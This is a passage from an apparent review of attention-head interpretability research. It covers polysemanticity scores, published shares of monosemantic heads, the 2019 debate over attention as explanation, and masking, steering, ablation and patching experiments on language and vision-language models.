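| Same word | "bank" and "bank", both lenders | "bank" as a lender and "bank" beside a river |
| Different word | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

In all nine language models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, neuron activity overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the first kind of pair and 0.076 for the second.

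Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the difference as

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

where each term is the average overlap for one kind of pair. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. If a shared word adds w to the overlap and a shared meaning adds m, then R = (w − m)/(w + m), and the word's share of the combined effect is (1 + R)/2. That gives about 87% in the first layer and 65% in the last. The effects were close to additive in these models, so this is a reasonable approximation.

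Much of the early effect may come directly from the input, where GPT-2 gives a word the same token vector whatever it means. Those vectors alone gave an R of 0.71.

When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard polysemanticity scores to their ambiguous words, about 57% of the input pairs that activated flagged neurons shared a word. That figure is a share of input pairs, not of mislabelled neurons. Correcting for shared words reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one GPT-2 layer and 10.4% on average across layers. They consider this a lower bound, but most of the neurons kept their label.

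The outputs of attention layers showed the same ordering at every layer of every model. Ait Hou and Hwa joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so we can't tell from this result how many individual heads have the wrong label. It is still a reason to look for shared words before calling two behaviours unrelated. For example, researchers could replace "bank" with "lender" in the article about loans. If the head's behaviour disappears, it probably depended on the word, and the head's responses to the two topics may be one behaviour.

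Such a head would have one meaning at the level of spelling and two at the level of sense, so a label should specify the level. Shared words can't explain every apparent case of polysemanticity, because the line-width head's years, split words and newlines have no word in common.

### Comparing the published shares

Published shares of monosemantic heads range from almost none to all of them:

| Heads counted | What counts as one role | Share |
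|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, all layers | all ten features related | 9.7% |
| | one or two exceptions allowed | 15.3% |
| Six CLIP models, last four layers | all five sentences fit the label | 16.7–32.8% |
| | one exception allowed | 43.7–62.5% |
| Mistral-7B, all layers | nearly pure in one of twelve operations | 0.1% |
| | nearly pure in one of four families | 18.7% |
| A small language model | fits one of a few broad classes | 100% |

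The last row comes from *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), which classifies four heads as previous-token or induction heads and all the others as "multigram" heads, a class that covers matching brackets, fixed phrases, and phrases with gaps in them. Almost every example fits its head's class, though some do only after further inspection by hand. With narrower classes, many of these heads might fall into more than one, and the paper doesn't claim that every head is monosemantic.

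Different definitions can give very different shares for the same model and text, as the two Mistral-7B rows from Oskin's census show. In that census, even counting attention to distant function words as another operation moved 73 heads from "diffuse" to "mixed".

The results for CLIP also depend on which labels are accepted. In one of the smaller models that Madasu and colleagues studied, 11 of 48 heads (22.9%) got a perfect score. Seven of those 11 are labelled "Objects" or "Subjects", which are hardly narrower than "foreground". Rejecting those labels would reduce the share to 8.3%, and accepting every head with at most one exception would raise it to 43.7%. That range is wider than the range in the share of perfect scores across all six models.

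The share also depends on the model. Under the same definition, the highest share among the CLIP models is about twice the lowest. Between models of the same design, changing the training data shifts the share by 6 to 8 percentage points, though that is only three to five heads. Larger models don't consistently have more heads with many different patterns. When Katzy and colleagues grouped attention maps by shape in three StarCoder2 models, the middle-sized one had more such heads than the largest.

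The effect of the test inputs is harder to estimate, because none of these counts was repeated on the same heads with a different kind of text or image. But a change of definition can easily produce a gap as large as the one between GPT-2 and CLIP.

### Tests that could limit the breadth

One remedy is to require a description to predict attention on inputs that its writer hasn't seen. Hayes and colleagues did this on a large scale with their Python programs. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best-fitting program was written for a different head. Many programs are therefore general enough to fit several heads, and two heads with the same program may still do different things. Hayes and colleagues warn that their six categories of program may also hide important differences.

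The categories do exclude some behaviours, however. When Hayes and colleagues replaced heads' attention with programs from the wrong category, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by more than 1,000% by the time they had replaced 5% to 10% of heads. Deleting the same heads did less damage.

The programs were ranked only by how well they fitted, so extra branches were not penalised. A penalty for length would make the choice of breadth more explicit, with "foreground object" losing points for accuracy and "dog or ball" for length. But a program's length depends on the tools it can call. These programs could call ready-made tools for analysing grammar, so a rule about verbs would be short, while a rule about a property with no such tool would be long.

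Comparing features under the head's own weights depends less on vocabulary. So far, Luger and colleagues have applied this comparison to a few features of the answer-selection and line-width heads. They have not set a threshold for how close two features must be to count as the same, and people still have to interpret the features.

Splitting a head would be a more direct test. Luger and colleagues propose a three-way split of the line-width head but haven't carried it out. If it worked, it would be reasonable to count three behaviours.

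Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, have split the output side of heads in an open CLIP model. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a head's OV circuit as a sum:

W_V·W_O = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A head in this model has 64 parts, which add up exactly to its OV circuit. Each part reads along one direction, u, and writes along another, v, with strength σ. Gentile and colleagues described each part with a few phrases from a large vocabulary. One part's phrases included "pink red" and "scarlet reds". Another's included "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which have little in common except the number two.

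Rebuilding the last layer's output directions from such phrases hardly changed CLIP's accuracy at classifying images, so the descriptions preserve much of the information that matters for classification. Their apparent coherence is weaker evidence, because the method favours phrases similar to those it has already chosen.

This split can't show how many meanings a head has. A head that writes only colours would still have parts for different colours, and the procedure produces perpendicular directions whether or not the head's roles are separate. All the parts also share the head's original attention map. Gentile and colleagues leave the query and key weights to future work, so their method couldn't separate the line-width head's three ways of attending.

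A complete split would also need a rule for when to stop, because someone could split the years behaviour again by century and still reproduce the head. One possible rule is to accept a split only if each new head needs far fewer query and key directions than the original. If every new head still needs nearly all of them, the split has only grouped the inputs and hasn't found separate mechanisms.

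## Whether the label predicts what happens when a head is changed

Calling a head a "dog head" because its attention maps are bright on dogs suggests that removing it would make the model worse at recognising dogs and at little else. Labelling a head by its output suggests that removing it would make the model lose whatever concept the head writes. If the real units are spread over several heads, removing any one head may do very little. Researchers can test these predictions by changing heads, but the results depend heavily on how they make the change and what they compare it with.

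### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

An earlier version of this argument concerned simpler models. Many text classifiers at the time were recurrent networks, which update a running state after each word of a text. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the states, and researchers often displayed the weights as an explanation of the prediction.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against this practice. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They first compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much a small change to each word would change the output. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged only 0.08 to 0.47,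 depending on the dataset.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. In one negative film review, the model put a lot of weight on "waste", but a different set of weights that emphasised "was" gave essentially the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random moved the output by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. Finding diabetes in hospital notes was an exception. A few words are nearly decisive in that task, and shuffling the weights on notes about diabetic patients changed the prediction a great deal.

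Some of the disagreement probably came from mixing, the same problem that made a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attend to the word "a". In a recurrent network, the state at "waste" also contains information about other words. When Jain and Wallace used a simple model that processes each word separately, the average correlations rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests a weaker claim, that the weights rank the states entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those states contain. Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. On each of four datasets, at least 84% of decisions stayed the same both after this removal and after the removal of a randomly chosen weight, although the layer usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. A question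 about sport may mention sport in several sentences, so the model can use one of them and still reach the same decision without it.

Serrano and Smith also removed states one after another until the decision changed. Removing them in order of weight usually took fewer removals than removing them at random. But in ten of the 16 models that mix information between words, ordering them by gradient took fewer removals than ordering them by weight for more than half of the documents.

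Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) wrote the best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce such weights. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong.

In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all. On two news datasets, making all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by less than 0.01. Changing the weights on such a task is therefore weak evidence about attention in general. For the other datasets, they trained whole models to give the same predictions as the original while attending differently. These models' attention weights differed less from the original's than the alternative weights Jain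 and Wallace had found.

Finally, they gave various weights to a much simpler network that sees each word on its own. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
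| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three of the four tasks, so they weren't arbitrary. On the anaemia task, the alternative weights worked just as well, so Jain and Wallace's objection still applies there. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a later overview of the debate concluded that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

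Both sides studied one attention layer and asked which words mattered. A transformer has hundreds of heads, so we can also ask which heads matter and whether their attention maps can identify them.

### Twelve ways to find the same heads

Researchers who study vision-language models often look for the heads that attend to the part of an image a question is about. Kadir and Sonntag examined the usual score for this. For head h in layer ℓ, it is

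M(ℓ, h) = average over examples of (1/|Q|) Σ_{i in Q} Σ_{j in T} Aᵢⱼ

Here T is the set of image tokens in the target region, and Q is the attention source, the set of tokens whose rows of attention weights go into the score. The inner sum is the weight one source token puts on the region, and the outer sum averages this over the source tokens.

The choice of Q can greatly change a head's rank. For the question "Find the truck", a hypothetical head might put 0.1 of its weight on the truck from "Find", 0.2 from "the" and 0.6 from "truck", but only 0.05 from the last token of the prompt. Its score would be 0.3, the average over the three words, if Q is the question, but 0.05 if Q is the last token.

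Kadir and Sonntag varied three choices. The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck."). The attention source was the last prompt token, the question's tokens, or the tokens of the generated answer. The images were strips of six comic panels or of six photographs. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions of the score. For each version, they took the 100 highest-scoring heads of the model Qwen3-VL-8B, which is about 9% of its heads, and counted how many stayed in the top 100 when they changed one choice:

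| What changed | Heads shared, out of 100 (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only a different half of the same data | – | 96–99 |
| Image set | 84 | 78–91 |
| Type of question | 55 | 35–79 |
| Attention source | 49 | 36–79 |

Two random sets of this size would share about nine heads, so even the lowest of these overlaps is far above chance. Switching from comics to photographs kept most of the heads, but changing the attention source typically replaced half of them. A researcher who used only one source would see no sign of this, because the score is very stable when repeated on new data of the same kind.

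### Masking and steering

Kadir and Sonntag then intervened on all 12 sets in two ways. The first, masking, tests whether the model depends on the heads. It makes the heads' attention scores for every image token so low that the softmax gives those tokens no weight, while the other heads can still attend to the image. The model had to identify which of four things a photograph showed. The masking score is the drop in the probability of the right answer, minus the drop for an unrelated photograph that shows none of the four.

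The second, steering, tests whether the heads can control the answer. The model saw four pictures in a grid, each matching one answer. Kadir and Sonntag forced a set of heads to attend to one picture by adding 10,000 to their attention scores for it and subtracting 10,000 for the rest of the image. If c is the correct answer and d is a wrong one, then

steering score = P(c when steered to c's picture) − P(c when steered to d's picture)

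A set that raised P(c) to 0.8 in the first case and lowered it to 0.3 in the second would score 0.5. Comparing two steers of the same heads cancels side effects that don't depend on the direction.

These are the scores of the 12 sets:

| Question and attention source | Masking: comics, photographs | Steering: comics, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Position, last token | −0.009, −0.002 | −0.003, 0.159 |
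| Position, answer | 0.017, 0.038 | 0.033, 0.073 |
| Position, question | 0.043, 0.036 | 0.139, 0.169 |
| Object, last token | 0.002, −0.002 | −0.303, −0.132 |
| Object, answer | 0.030, 0.010 | 0.078, 0.102 |
| Object, question | 0.116, 0.126 | 0.173, 0.148 |

Masking either of the two sets in the last row had a larger effect than masking any of 250 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, by 17 to 19 standard deviations. Only these two sets remained significant after correcting for the 12 sets tested. The effect was moderate in absolute terms, as the probability of the right answer fell from 0.995 to about 0.88.

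General damage to the model doesn't explain this result, because masking three whole layers or 400 random heads gave a score of at most 0.025. Masking the 100 heads that attend most to the image gave −0.002, so a head can attend heavily to the image even if the model doesn't depend on it.

Kadir and Sonntag also found that masking the necessary heads only at the tokens of the question and the answer options had as much effect as masking them everywhere, while masking them only at the last token had none. The heads apparently bring visual information to the words of the question, and other heads can pass it on from there. This would explain why scoring attention from the last token misses them.

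With steering, by contrast, every set tied with or lost to at least two of its 20 random counterparts from the same layers. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. Four of the position sets beat every random set matched to them on both layer and attention to the image, but the scores of those random sets varied just as widely.

The strength of the intervention may be part of the reason. A difference of 10 between two attention scores already makes one weight about 22,000 times the other, so adding 10,000 to the chosen picture's scores puts all of a head's weight on that picture, regardless of what its QK circuit computes. The test therefore overrides the behaviour that the heads were selected for, and mainly measures what their OV circuits do with the picture. In a pilot with weaker steering, several of the discovered sets did seem to differ in effect from random ones.

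### Gaze heads and visual retrieval heads

Two of the 12 versions come from earlier claims about particular kinds of head. Gandikota and Bau introduced "gaze heads" in 2026, using position questions and the last token to find them. They reported that the model's answers followed the steered comic panel 83.1% of the time. Kadir and Sonntag point out that the comparison used only one random set of heads. Random sets vary so much that one draw can't show whether gaze heads are special. In a broader test on 11 tasks, gaze heads scored 0.139, and one random set from the same layers scored 0.102, or 73% as much.

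Qwen3-VL-8B could identify an object without its "gaze heads", and these heads were hardly better than others for controlling its answers. The name may still describe where they attend.

The case for "visual retrieval heads" is stronger. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* asked 11 models to draw a box around an object described in words. Masking the 20 top-scoring heads lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. The models still wrote properly formatted boxes but put them in the wrong places, as one would expect if the masked heads locate objects. This test also used only one random set, but the effects of random sets vary much less under masking than under steering.

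The two studies disagree about where attention is best scored from. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* found the most important heads by scoring attention from the answer, whereas Kadir and Sonntag got larger effects by scoring it from the question. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model writing a bounding box produces several coordinates and can attend to the image again for each one, while a model choosing an answer writes a single letter. If so, whether a head is necessary depends on the task, as its role can.

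Whether the label predicts the effect of changing a head can also depend on the model. Gaze-style heads chosen from the last token were unnecessary in most of the models tested, but in Qwen3.5-9B, masking them lowered the score by 0.223, about as much as masking the other sets.

These results also don't establish the role of any single head. The two most necessary sets shared 85 heads, and masking only the 15 heads unique to either set had no detectable effect. Masking small groups of the heads shared by several query-based sets also had no detectable effect. Masking the top 20 heads had a small effect and masking the top 100 had a much larger one, so the evidence supports labeling the group more than it supports labeling individual heads.

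### Removing the wrong thing

Masking and steering change where a head attends, while ablation removes everything the head contributes. Ablation is easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found an error in existing code meant to switch off single heads of GPT-2 Small.

The model joins the results of a layer's 12 heads, 64 numbers each, before multiplying them by the output matrix, so each number that comes out can depend on all 12 heads. The faulty code set 64 numbers to zero after this multiplication. Suppose a layer has two heads that produce one number each, a and b, and the output matrix turns these into a + b and a − b. Setting the first output to zero leaves a − b, which still depends on both heads. Removing the first head requires setting a to zero before the multiplication, which leaves b and −b.

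Huang compared the two methods on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. (Bahador's spectrogram ablations avoided this error by zeroing each head's own weights.)

Accuracy can also hide the effect of an ablation. GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of a set of addition problems. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so no ablation could appear to harm addition. On copying, the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. That probability could fall a long way without changing accuracy, as long as the right word remained the most likely one. Huang therefore measured log-probability.

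With the correct method, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 0.66. None of 1,000 random groups of five heads had as large an average effect, and neither did any of 1,000 groups from the same layers.

These heads matter for copying, but it is less clear that they are specific to copying, because removing them also hurt addition. The difference between the two effects was 0.139, and 7.8% of random groups had a difference at least that large. In a larger repeat, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27.4% of random groups matched or exceeded it. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the difference stood out from the random groups, so the result varies even between similar models.

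These five heads are surprising because this is a standard task for induction heads. Three are in the first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last. None is 5.1, 5.5 or 6.9, which had been labelled induction heads on the basis of their features. It may be that when one of these induction heads is ablated, the others make up for the loss, while the early heads supply information that much of the model needs. If so, a head's correct label would be a poor guide to the size of its ablation effect, and vice versa.

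Setting a head's output to zero can also put the model in a state that never occurred in training, which may cause some of the harm. Replacing the output with its average disturbs the model less, but Huang didn't test whether the results hold with that method.

### When other heads can take over

Ablating one head at a time can miss a role that several heads share. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, where they asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. They blocked each head's flow of information from image to text by replacing the image tokens' keys and values with averages. In 80% of cases, no single head of LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer.

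They therefore blocked many heads at once, in many different combinations, and fitted a linear model to the results:

predicted score = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the corresponding head is intact and 0 if it is blocked. The score measures the model's support for the right answer, scaled to be 1 with all heads intact and 0 with all of them blocked. The coefficient θ estimates how much each head contributes.

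A linear model fitted to combinations of blocked heads can detect heads that single ablations miss. Suppose, for example, that either of two heads is enough to give a score of 1, and the score is 0 only if both are blocked. Blocking just one changes nothing, so both would look useless in single ablations. Over all four combinations, the average score is 1 when a given head is intact and 0.5 when it is blocked, so the linear model gives each head a coefficient of 0.5.

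The fit was good for such a simple model, explaining on average more than 77% of the variation in every model tested. It can't represent the interaction between two backup heads exactly, but it does detect them.

Kim and colleagues then counted how many of the top heads they had to keep, with all others blocked, to preserve 80% of the score, and how many they had to block, with all others intact, to bring the score down to 20%. The second number was much larger, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Redundancy would produce this result. If ten heads could each supply the answer, keeping one would be enough, but preventing the answer would require blocking all ten.

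A small ablation effect is therefore compatible with any label. Kim and colleagues connect their result with attention superposition, but several heads can share a function without any of them having a second one.

The coefficients did not correlate significantly with how much attention weight each head put on the image. For individual image tokens, contributions estimated in the same way did correlate with attention weight (0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B), although many tokens with high weight contributed little. An attention map may therefore be more useful for finding the relevant part of a photograph than for choosing which head to study.

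### Which role did the ablation remove?

Even a large and reliable effect is hard to interpret if the head has several roles. Suppose a head does induction and also attends to closing brackets, and removing it makes the model worse at completing code. Code contains both repeated names and brackets, so the result doesn't show which role the model was relying on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* notes that ablation can show that such a head is important but not what function it serves.

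A narrower intervention can help test a head's behaviours separately. One study of head 1.4 did this by changing its attention at one token at a time. Another method, activation patching, leaves the head in place and replaces its output with the one it produces on a slightly different input.

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) used patching to find the heads that Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses to count. They made pairs of images with different numbers of black dots but otherwise the same layout. While the model processed one image, they replaced a head's output with its output for the other image and measured how much the answer changed. Anything else the head does should be nearly the same for both images, so the change in the answer should come mainly from information about number.

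By this test, 43 of the model's 784 heads were important for counting. Che and colleagues report that many of the specialised heads they identified are also used for visual reasoning in general. Training the model only on counting simple shapes raised its average score on other visual reasoning tasks by 1.54%. This fits their finding, though the training could also have helped in other ways.

Patching can show that a head carries information about number, but not that it carries nothing else. A head used in several tasks is not necessarily polysemantic, because it might have a single role, such as picking out separate objects, that helps with many of them.

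### Defining polysemantic heads by ablation

*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* uses ablation to define polysemantic heads. It starts from pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a large red square and a large blue square. It measures how similar the model's overall representations of the two images are, switches off a head, and measures the similarity again. If the change exceeds a threshold, the head affects how the model separates red from blue. A head that has such effects for several distinct attributes counts as polysemantic.

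The paper used this test to compare two versions of MaskGIT, an image generator. The version trained with an extra objective was better at producing combinations of attributes it hadn't seen and had fewer polysemantic heads. Comparing versions is a good use of the definition because any arbitrary choices in the test apply to both.

Under this definition, a head that attends to a single compact region but affects both colour and shape would count as polysemantic. But the label for an individual head depends on the threshold, as three invented heads show:

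| Head | Effect on colour | Effect on shape | Effect on size | Label with threshold 0.05 | Label with threshold 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | polysemantic | monosemantic |
| L | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | polysemantic | polysemantic |
| M | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | no label | no label |

Head K's label changes although the head is the same. Head L might have three roles, or it might do one basic job without which the model can't represent anything, as the early heads in Huang's copying test do. Head M might be idle, or it might have two roles that other heads can take over.

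The researchers also have to choose in advance which attributes to test. That works for artificial images of coloured shapes, where they know everything that varies. In photographs, a head could affect both colour and an attribute nobody thought to test, and it would still count as monosemantic. Conversely, a head that detects outlines may affect both shape and size, and whether that is one meaning or two again depends on how broadly a role is defined.
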